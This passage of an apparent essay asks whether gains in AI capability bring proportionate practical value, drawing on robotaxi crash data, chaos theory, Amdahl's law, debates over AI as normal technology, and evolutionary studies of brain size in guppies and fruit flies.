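Suppose a machine's error rate falls exponentially. It adds no value while people are still better, because they keep doing the job. Once it overtakes them, its value climbs quickly, then flattens out as it approaches R. Over a long period, the value curve looks like a single step. According to the post, however, better answers might also improve other tasks or lead people to use the service more.

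In this model, a perfect machine can add at most the human error rate multiplied by R − W, which is the value lost to human mistakes. That loss is close to nothing for sorting holiday photographs but enormous for driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 36,560 deaths on American roads in 2018.

Human drivers are nevertheless very reliable per mile. The same paper puts the American average at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, so drivers get through 99.9998% of miles without one. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated traffic, and the simulated car crashed about once every 240 miles. It got through 99.6% of miles without a crash, which would be an excellent accuracy on ImageNet, but its crash rate was about 2,000 times the human rate. The simulator had given the software the true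 positions of everything around it, so perfect recognition wouldn't have prevented the crashes.

Waymo's self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles with no human driver, up to June 2026. The cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with a serious or fatal injury were 95% less frequent. The share of miles without an injury crash rose by about 0.0003 percentage points, which amounts to 841 fewer crashes over the distance driven.

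The company calculates these figures itself, but it uses crash reports required by law and publishes the data. Insurance claims also show a reduction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids. The comparisons don't cover every kind of driving. Waymo leaves out motorways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

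Further gains may be harder to get. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which now make up almost half of the injury crashes that remain. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The overall reduction has also hardly changed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. But the totals combine old and new software, and Waymo has since moved into new areas, so they don't reliably show how fast the software is improving.

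The choice of scale also matters when measuring driving safety. Waymo recommends counting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. In its example, one system improves from 750,000 miles per crash to a million, and another from 250,000 to 500,000. Both gain 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes and the second 50% fewer. Each crash does its own harm and doesn't affect later journeys, so counting miles per crash exaggerates progress. For a fixed amount of driving, each tenfold cut in crashes prevents only a tenth as many as the one before.

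As errors get rarer, they also get harder to measure. At the national rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, which the company considers too few to judge its effect on deaths. A fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 220 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower than the national rate, and 2.2 billion miles to show that it was ten times lower.

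A low average error rate can hide a mistake that recurs in one rare situation. In December 2025 Waymo issued a software recall because its cars sometimes passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a pupil was crossing. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the American road safety regulator is now investigating whether the fix worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. A few dozen violations barely change a crash rate over hundreds of millions of miles, but they can affect whether a city wants the cars near its schools.

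### Which tasks keep rewarding accuracy?

Tests with a fixed set of questions have a ceiling. Models reached the ceiling on MNIST when they misclassified almost no digits, and ImageNet's original labels put its ceiling well below 100%. A model at the ceiling may still have a lot of room to improve, but measuring that improvement requires a harder test.

Thresholds are common where someone can easily deal with the remaining mistakes, for example by putting down the wrong item or ordering a second medical test. Where nobody can, the threshold is much higher. A robotaxi company saves the cost of a driver only when the car is safe enough to drive alone, and a car that is safe on 99.6% of miles falls far short of that.

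Greater accuracy remains useful beyond the threshold if people find more demanding uses for it. Raising a screening test's specificity from 99.9% to 99.99% hardly helps with a disease that affects one person in a hundred, but it may make screening possible for a disease that affects one in 10,000. If a fleet of cars grows tenfold, its crash rate must fall tenfold just to keep the number of crashes the same. The sceptic's examples level off because they hold the task fixed while the system improves. They are good evidence that a machine gains little from getting better at a job it already does well, but they can't show how much it would gain from being able to do a harder one.

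## Do large gains in capability bring large gains in practical value?

Sometimes they do, and sometimes a huge gain in capability is worth very little. Much depends on what a task needs besides intelligence.

Computing power has grown far more than the benefits people get from it. On the blog of Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that decades of doubling every 18 months had made computing about ten billion times more powerful but hadn't made anyone ten billion times happier. Each doubling can help to find drugs or evaluate treatments, but Felten thought health improved more like a savings account paying 1% a year. Computing power is different from intelligence, though. Someone with a faster computer still has to think of something useful to do with it, and a capable enough machine could do some of that thinking.

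### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error exceeds some limit L. If the error in the starting measurements is e, the forecast stays useful for

T = 2 × log₂(L / e) days.

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately extends the forecast by 2 × log₂ 10, or about 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount, so measuring a thousand times more accurately would add only about 20 days. The real gains are probably even smaller. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the smallest errors grow fastest, in which case each improvement adds less time than the one before and the total gain has a limit.

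In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses chaos as an example of a problem that intelligence can't do much about. He writes that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.

Hurricane forecasts still had room to improve. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry compared the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, but predicted their strength only about as well. If errors double every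 two days, a one-day gain makes errors 29% smaller at any given range, so the two reports describe improvements of similar size, though they compare the model with different forecasts.

Based on the chaos formula, we would expect a modest cut in error to extend a reliable forecast by one day. That day may still be worth a lot. For example, a city that needs three days to evacuate would get little use from a forecast it can trust for only two, but one more day would give it enough warning.

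We can also sometimes control a process instead of predicting it. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* repeats a maxim, credited to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we should predict stable processes and control unstable ones. We can't steer a hurricane, but we can set a room's temperature with a thermostat instead of forecasting it.

### Experiments and data

Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover, and these waits add up when each experiment builds on the last.

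Suppose developing a drug takes six year-long experiments in a row, with four months of thinking after each. The project takes eight years. A machine that thought instantly would cut that to six years, while one that thought no faster than people but chose experiments well enough to need only three would cut it to four.

So the value of intelligence in science depends heavily on how many experiments it can replace, and Amodei is optimistic about this. He thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His best example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He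 adds that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.

The CRISPR story is decent evidence that a missing idea can delay a field for decades. But it is a success story, and old clues look more obvious once the answer is known. People who make more than one discovery may also owe some of their later success to the money and staff that their first discovery brought them.

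AI's record in science suggests that data matters a great deal. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the clearest breakthroughs have come in fields that already had good data, such as structural biology and materials science, rather than in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models.

### Bottlenecks

Most projects have several stages, and AI may speed up only some of them. If a fraction f of the time goes into stages that become s times faster, the whole project becomes

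1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Take a 100-day project in which AI does 90 days' work a hundred times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other ten remain, so the project takes 10.9 days and is about nine times faster.

| Share of the work sped up | Overall gain if that part is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
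| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Along each row, making AI faster at the work it already does soon adds little to the project's overall speed. The gains grow down the columns, as AI takes over more of the remaining stages. With a hundredfold speed-up, extending AI from 50% of the work to 90% makes the project between four and five times faster, and extending it from 90% to 99% makes it more than five times faster again.

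Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply a more general version of this idea to the whole economy. They divide it into physical work and intelligence work, meaning anything that people can do remotely. In a simple form of their model, output is

Y = (aP^ρ + (1 − a)I^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where P is what the physical sector produces, I is what the intelligence sector produces, and a is the weight on physical work. The number ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. Let a be one half, keep P fixed at 1, and raise I from 1 to 100. If ρ is −1, total output rises from 1 to 1.98 and can never reach 2, exactly as in the top row of the table. If ρ is 0.5, output rises to 30 and has no ceiling, although each extra unit of intelligence still adds less than the one before.

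Kording and Marinescu think intelligence and physical work mostly need each other. Improved teaching materials, for instance, still need a teacher and a classroom. But Kording and Marinescu based their value for how easily intelligence can replace physical work on estimates of how easily manufacturers replace workers with machines. Their case for a ceiling on the gains from intelligence therefore depends on how similar the two kinds of substitution are.

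The ceiling may also be high. Kording and Marinescu note that 60% of workers could work from home at the height of the pandemic. If AI did 60% of all work instantly and nothing else changed, the economy would be 2.5 times as productive under the bottleneck formula, which is a finite but very large gain.

### Contests

A small advantage can be worth a great deal when the winner takes everything. Gwern uses chess as an example. Chess ratings are defined so that a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score

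1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. In 2016 the best chess program, Komodo, had a rating of 3358, and the world champion Magnus Carlsen had peaked at about 2882. The gap of 476 points gives the program an expected score of 94%. Ignoring draws, it would win a best-of-five match about 99.8% of the time.

The longer a contest runs, the more likely a slightly better player is to win it. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round wins a best-of-five match 59% of the time, a best-of-101 match 84% of the time, and a best-of-1,001 match more than 99.9% of the time.

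Small improvements can also have large effects in business. Gwern mentions shipping companies, whose profits are only a few per cent of revenue. If a company keeps $3 of every $100 it takes in, cutting its costs by 1.5% raises its profit by almost half. Improvements can also multiply. If a scientist's output is the product of eight factors, improving each by 10% more than doubles the output.

These examples show that a small gain in skill can have large consequences, but further gains eventually bring smaller benefits. If two chess players are equally rated, an extra 100 rating points raises one player's expected score from 50% to 64%. For a player already 476 points ahead, the same gain raises it from 94% to under 97%. Some problems also already have solutions close to the best possible. Gwern notes that by 2007 there was a route through 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible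 length, so no planner could shorten it by more than that.

The winner's gain is often someone else's loss. If every shipping company buys the same planning software, none keeps an advantage, though customers benefit from lower prices. Large returns to one competitor are therefore weak evidence that the world as a whole becomes much richer. They are better evidence about conflict, where a small lead in hacking or military planning could decide who wins.

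### New tasks

Value can also jump when a system becomes good enough to do something that was previously impossible. The reliability threshold for driverless cars is one example, and rockets are another. A rocket's final speed is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its mass at launch divided by its mass when the fuel runs out. Reaching orbit takes roughly 9.4 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of 1 km/s, about what gunpowder produces, the rocket would have to weigh some 12,000 times as much at launch as it does empty. Raising the exhaust speed about fourfold, to the 4.4 km/s that liquid hydrogen and oxygen can reach, lowers the ratio to about 8.5 and makes reaching orbit feasible.

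Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked this out in 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. JS Denain and Anson Ho use his calculation in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) to argue for more work of the same kind. They think it's quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it could do all of AI research. But they think too little attention has gone to how hard particular technologies would be to build, even with an enormous number of expert AI workers. Ajeya Cotra, for example, expects such a population of AIs to develop things like molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two into the process.

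Their proposal has three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely, such as a probe that lands in another star system and builds copies of itself.
2. Specify the AI: how capable it is, how many copies run, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would need, or what resources.

Denain and Ho answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would come up with by using weaker AI to set a lower bound. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones surely could too. But if those billion AIs failed, a smarter one might still succeed. Denain and Ho also admit that they chose their historical examples, and that a list of failed predictions might look much less encouraging.

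In one public estimate, Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and calculated that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. If he's right, physical capital would grow along with intelligence instead of staying fixed, and the ceiling in Kording and Marinescu's model would rise as capital grew.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

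Amodei proposes looking at the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. These returns can be low when something else is in short supply, just as an air force with too few planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. The other limits he lists include the speed of the outside world, lack of data, unpredictability, human constraints such as laws and habits, and physical limits.

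He expects these limits to hold AI back badly at first, but thinks it will gradually find ways around most of them, though not around the laws of physics. For example, AI might learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, design tools that collect new data, or help to simplify clinical trials.

Amodei also uses the idea to play down recursive self-improvement. In a footnote, he says powerful AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but the effect will be smaller than one might imagine because marginal returns to intelligence fall. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a response on LessWrong, objects that he seems to assume that for five to ten years there will be a million AIs slightly smarter than the smartest people and perhaps 100 times faster, without arguing that progress would stop near the level of top humans.

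That objection seems right. Slow clinical trials are a reason to expect medicine to lag behind AI, but they shouldn't slow AI research, because training a better model doesn't require a clinical trial. In the same footnote, Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly. His argument limits what an intelligence explosion would do for the rest of science in its first years, and leaves open whether one happens.

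### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slower change than Amodei does. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. Someone has to turn a new capability into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each of these stages limits how fast change can happen, and a better model removes few of those limits.

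One of their examples comes from hospitals, and the AI Futures Project quotes it in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The health software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests. But in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

In a later guide to their essay AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they hardly discuss recursive self-improvement. An AI can improve its own design, but they think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside that design. They also think people come close to the best possible performance in some important tasks. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against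 their own interests.

The writer Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for accuracy in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they have reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant human forecasters who use polls, statistics and computers, and can use AI as well, rather than the biological brain. They think most of the remaining error is impossible to remove with the available data. This resembles the argument from chaos, but it remains a conjecture because nobody has a doubling time for elections to put into a formula.

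The best objection to their main thesis is that earlier technologies couldn't help with their own adoption. Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to rearrange their buildings around electric motors. An AI that can do most office work could write the software that connects it to existing systems, train the staff, or run a new company that never had the old procedures. Slow adoption so far doesn't rule this out, because a technology with unusual effects might also start slowly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes this point and calls the inference from gradual impact to normal technology a non sequitur.

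Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is reasonable for some industries. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the harm from the delay is widely recognized. The obstacle is getting institutions to agree on a change, and a more intelligent machine would have no authority over that decision. Their argument is weaker in software, where a newcomer can sell a better product without anyone's permission.

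Kapoor and Narayanan themselves make an exception for crime and sabotage. In May 2026 they acknowledged in *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Their case for safety therefore rests on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers, and on investment in resilience. An AI laboratory can also use its own models for research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt them.

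### Do the most able people keep gaining?

Kording and Marinescu also cite research showing that people with higher IQs aren't proportionately more successful. But IQ describes where someone ranks among other people, so a person with an IQ of 150 isn't one and a half times as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 100. It's therefore hard to say what proportionate success would mean.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth provides evidence on whether more ability keeps bringing more success at the very top. It began in 1971 and follows Americans who did exceptionally well on a university entrance test at about age 13. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) looked only at people in the top 1% and found that higher scores at 13 still predicted more doctorates, patents and income some twenty years later.

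In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) looked at the whole range of ability, using four long-term studies of more than 48,000 people in the United States and Britain. Higher ability in youth went with better results later in life for most of the outcomes they examined, including education, work and health, and they found no threshold beyond which more ability stopped helping.

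Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) seem to contradict this in *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*. They compared the wages of Swedish men with their scores on a military entrance test. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off. It was slightly lower among the very highest earners, as Kording and Marinescu also report.

The two findings are compatible, because Keuschnigg and his co-authors measured how able high earners are, not how much able people earn. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are exceptionally able and earn twice as much as the others. Ten of the 1,000 then win a lottery and become the richest. On average, only one of the ten will be exceptionally able, so average ability is lower among them than among the people just below them, even though exceptional ability still doubles a person's pay apart from lottery winnings.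 The Swedish data suggest that luck, family background or other traits decide who reaches the highest incomes, but they don't show that extra ability stops raising pay.

None of this is strong evidence about machines, because people differ so little from one another. Gwern points out that the number of digits people can repeat backwards ranges only from about three to seven. Suppose, generously, that the most capable person is twice as capable as a typical one, on a scale where such a comparison makes sense. Here are three ways value might depend on capability, all of which give the same values for typical and top humans.

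| Capability (typical human = 1) | Value if returns diminish (log₂ x) | Value if returns are constant (x − 1) | Value if returns increase ((x² − 1)/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 99 | 3,333 |

Within the human range, the three curves are so close that we could hardly tell them apart using data as noisy as careers and incomes. At 100 times human capability, they differ by a factor of about 500. People also can't be copied, so a study of human careers can't measure the value of running millions of copies of a powerful AI at ten to a hundred times human speed, as Amodei expects companies to do.

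### What AI has been worth so far

Mathematics needs no laboratory or field trials, and a computer can check a finished proof. If experiments and bottlenecks hold AI back elsewhere, AI should advance fastest in mathematics, and it has. In December 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. Radar Digital (December 2026) reports in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* that a team of AI agents did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems.

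A great result in mathematics can have little immediate practical value. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, using a proof from an internal Anthropic model. One assumption was that the time needed to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero grows essentially as n², where n is the length of the list. The new exponent is 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the time (1,000,000^0.0008 ≈ 1.01), and any extra overhead in the new method could easily cancel the saving. Later work may lower the exponent further, but so far the result's value is almost entirely theoretical.

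Most sciences do need experiments. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), 637 scientists in the United States and Britain estimated that AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week. In a 45-hour week, that would leave room for about 18% more work of the same kind. But the scientists also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) adds that some of the saved time goes into checking the AI's work.

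The bottleneck formula predicts this when AI speeds up reading, writing and thinking more than testing. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI helps much less in the lab. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) reports that when Google's Co-Scientist system proposed biomedical hypotheses, experts still chose which ones to test in the lab.

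Scientists are nevertheless optimistic. In an OpenAI survey of 250 respondents, 97.6% expected AI to bring forward an important discovery in their field. This measures expectations, not discoveries, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out. The seven hours saved each week are also the scientists' own estimate, and hours saved are a poor measure of discoveries. A growing backlog isn't necessarily a bad sign. If AI helps researchers pick the best of ten hypotheses instead of testing the only one they have, each experiment becomes more valuable even if the number of experiments stays the same.

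Company accounts and national statistics show smaller effects. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reported that output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. Meanwhile AI became much more capable, with the time horizon of the best models, as measured by METR, growing about fivefold between August 2025 and early 2026 alone.

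These figures would be hard to explain if practical value simply followed capability. They are consistent with both Kording and Marinescu, who expect physical work to limit what intelligence can add, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect organisations to take years to adapt. A physical bottleneck would still hold back companies that had fully reorganised around AI, whereas an adoption delay would end once they had reorganised. We can't tell these explanations apart using national averages, because the averages mix the few companies that have reorganised with the many that have barely begun.

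## If intelligence is so useful, why did evolution not produce more of it?

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, and a cleverer brain can solve more problems without doing that. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion draw a stronger conclusion from human history:

1. Intelligence made humans the dominant species.
2. Natural selection spreads traits that pay.
3. Selection for intelligence looks weak, since people still differ a great deal and the average person is well below the cleverest.
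4. So intelligence beyond the human level must pay little.

**The sceptic's argument needs "pay" to mean leaving surviving offspring in step 2 but solving problems in step 4.** The other steps also need care, because humans came to dominate as groups while selection acts mainly on individuals, and because weak selection for intelligence could mean either small benefits or large benefits cancelled out by large drawbacks.

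### What a bigger brain costs

The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. The biologist Tadeusz Kawecki writes in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that the share can reach half in infants. An animal that spends more energy on its brain has less left for growth, reproduction and fighting disease.

Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes how little energy other apes can spare for larger brains. Their brains have 20 to 40 billion neurons and use about 9% of their calories, and they may have to look for food for eight hours a day. Humans have 86 billion neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could feed that many only because they learned to cook, which makes more of the calories in food available. If she's right, brains grew when calories became easier to get, so extra neurons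 had been useful all along but had needed too much energy. However, the evidence is mostly a rough match between the dates of early fires and of larger skulls.

A larger brain can also make birth more difficult. Kawecki notes that the infant's large head may be a major reason why childbirth killed so many mothers and babies before modern medicine. It may also be one reason why human babies are born less developed than those of other apes.

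A child who matures slowly also takes up more of its parents' time. Suppose a woman can have children for 24 years. She would have eight if she gave birth every three years, but six if she gave birth every four. If larger brains lengthened the gap from three years to four, her children would have to be a third more likely to survive for her to raise as many.

### Guppies with bigger brains

Biologists can measure such drawbacks by breeding animals for larger brains. Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues did this with guppies, starting from three groups of 75 pairs. They couldn't weigh the brain of a living fish, so they let each pair produce at least two clutches and then dissected the parents, as *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* explains. They bred one line from the offspring of parents with large brains for their body length, and another from the offspring of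 parents with small ones.

After two generations, brains in the large-brained line were about 9% bigger than those in the small-brained line. The researchers then trained females to find food beside a card with either two or four symbols on it. When they showed the cards without food, the large-brained females more often swam to the correct side first.

Scientific American also reports that the large-brained fish had smaller guts, by 20% in males and 8% in females, and produced 19% fewer offspring. To make up for the smaller number, those offspring would have to survive about 23% more often. In a later test, *Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019) found that large-brained guppies had 22% shorter lives than small-brained ones in safe conditions, though their brains differed in size by only 12%.

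Much of what a brain is for doesn't arise in safe conditions. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that large-brained female fish survived better when they shared their water with predators, but found no such benefit for males. Whether a larger brain leads to more offspring therefore depends on the fish's sex and on which predators it faces.

The biologists Healy and Rowe doubted that the symbol test measured learning. They suggested that the small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, or that the large-brained fish might have preferred four symbols to two. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) replied that the fish had no other food and all ate every day, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no such preference. These are good answers. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal,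 Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) added that large-brained males learned the way through a maze faster when a female was waiting at the end.

The advantage doesn't extend to every task. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested females from the seventh generation on a problem in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and found that brain size made no difference to their strategy.

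The experiment also compares large-brained fish with small-brained ones, so it doesn't measure what a wild guppy would lose by having a slightly bigger brain. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello told National Geographic that she was wary of applying the result to other species, which may give up different things to support their brains. She wanted to see the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice.

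### Flies that learn faster

Frederic Mery and Kawecki bred fruit flies for their ability to learn. They offered the flies two places to lay eggs, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice, and added quinine to one. Flies dislike the taste of quinine but can't smell it. Three hours later the flies got fresh orange and pineapple without quinine, and Mery and Kawecki bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the fruit that hadn't been bitter. They switched which fruit had quinine between generations, so that an inborn preference for one fruit wouldn't help.

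The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test, but within two dozen generations all the selected populations showed some. They learned faster than unselected flies and remembered for longer. They were also better at linking a smell with violent shaking, so the improvement wasn't limited to learning about fruit.

The wild fly population contained the genetic variation for much better learning, and a year or two of breeding brought it out. This is evidence against the idea that evolution had already made flies as clever as it could.

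The improvement had drawbacks. Selected females lived 15% shorter lives than unselected ones and selected males 10% shorter, though this hardly matters in the wild, where few flies reach old age. Kawecki thinks a second drawback matters more. When larvae competed for scarce food with a standard white-eyed strain, unselected flies made up about 80% of the survivors. Good learners competing against the same strain made up only about 55%.

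The trade-off also works in reverse. Flies bred to grow up on poor food became worse learners. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% worse when young.

Better learning doesn't always have such large drawbacks. *What are the costs of learning?* reports on a parasitic wasp that was bred for fast learning and still lived as long as other wasps and laid as many eggs. The only sign of a drawback was that the ability gradually declined once the researchers stopped selecting for it. *Nematode mind* also notes that when one trait improves and another gets worse, the cause may be a single gene that affects both, rather than competition for the same resources.

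Animals that learn quickly sometimes even die earlier. In *The quick are the dead*, wild pheasants that were slow to reverse something they had learned survived longer. Sticking to an old habit may help a bird where the habit is usually right.

### Who gains from a clever idea?

Much of human dominance comes from shared knowledge, which people can use without being clever enough to have discovered it. Suppose a woman in a band of fifty works out how to smoke fish, and the extra food gives everyone in the band 5% more surviving children, but the brain that made the discovery possible leaves her with 2% fewer. She ends up with about 3% more than before while the others have 5% more, so her genes become slightly rarer within the band even though the band as a whole flourishes.

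Biologists call the others free riders. Her genes could still spread if she kept more of the benefit for herself, for example by gaining status and a better choice of partners, or if the people who copied her were mostly relatives carrying the same genes. Bands with more clever people might also displace neighbouring bands with fewer. But people marry into other bands, which keeps the bands genetically similar and weakens selection between them.

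So a trait can help a species a great deal while barely helping the individual who has it. The inventor of a vaccine may save millions of children, but selection on the inventor's genes depends on how many of those children carry the same genes.

Learning also changes how strongly selection acts on inborn differences. In another experiment, Mery and Kawecki bred flies to lay their eggs on orange, but first let some of them learn that pineapple was bitter. Those flies evolved a weaker inborn preference for orange than flies that got no lesson, presumably because the lesson makes up for a weak preference. When the researchers selected for pineapple instead, the lesson had the opposite effect. Culture could likewise have weakened selection for intelligence by letting everyone copy the best ideas, or strengthened it by rewarding those who copied well.

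### How weak must selection have been?

The breeder's equation gives the change in a trait from one generation to the next:

R = h²S.

The selection differential, S, is the difference between the parents' average, weighted by their number of offspring, and the whole population's average. The heritability, h², is the share of that difference that passes to the children. The response, R, is the resulting change in the population's average.

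Suppose people who are 15 IQ points above average raise 2% more children than average, people 15 points below raise 2% fewer, and so on in proportion. Then S is 0.3 IQ points. With a heritability of 0.5, the average rises by 0.15 points per generation. Nobody would notice that change, or the difference between 2.04 children and 2. But over 400 generations it adds up to 60 points, and the average person is then as intelligent as only about one in 30,000 people were at the start.

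| Extra children per 15 IQ points | Selection differential (IQ points) | Rise over 400 generations (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.015 | 3 |
| 0.5% | 0.075 | 15 |
| 2% | 0.3 | 60 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 300 |

Four hundred generations ago, or about 10,000 years, people were domesticating wheat and sheep. If selection had continued at 0.3 points throughout, their average IQ would have been 40 on today's scale, which is hard to believe. Selection for intelligence must have been weaker on average, or must have changed direction.

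The calculation is rough. Heritability was probably lower when hunger and disease caused more of the differences between people, and at 0.25 each rise in the table would be half as large. The equation also describes one generation at a time, and nobody knows whether variation and heritability would stay the same for 400 generations. But allowing for these problems doesn't make strong, steady selection plausible, because even a 30-point rise is difficult to reconcile with what people were doing 10,000 years ago.

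The third premise is therefore about right, as long as it refers to net selection. S combines every effect that intelligence has on the number of surviving children. If cleverer parents raised 10% more children because they found more food, but lost the same number through difficult births, S would be zero. It would also be zero if cleverness had no effect on either, so the equation can't show whether cleverness helped parents find food.

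### Why people still differ

People can differ in intelligence even under strong selection for it, because harmful mutations disappear slowly and new ones keep arising. A rare mutation that leaves its carriers with 1% fewer offspring becomes about 1% rarer each generation. At 29 years per generation, it takes about 2,000 years to become half as common.

Suppose a gene breaks in one of every 100,000 copies that parents pass on, and each broken copy costs its carrier 1% of offspring. Broken copies build up until selection removes them as fast as they appear, at a frequency of

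0.00001 / 0.01 = 0.001,

or one copy in a thousand. If 5,000 genes matter to the brain and everyone has two copies of each, the average person carries ten broken ones. Chance alone gives some people five and others fifteen. If each lowers IQ by a point, those people differ by ten points, even though selection acts against every one of these mutations.

Only about one person in 22,000 would carry none. On these made-up numbers, that person would be just ten points above average, but without any new genes. The most intelligent people alive needn't be close to the limit of what a human brain can do.

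Common genetic variants with tiny effects last even longer. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a typical one may take 10,000 to 100,000 generations to disappear if selection is holding a trait near its best value. Large differences in intelligence between people are therefore poor evidence that it never mattered.

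### Evidence from ancient DNA
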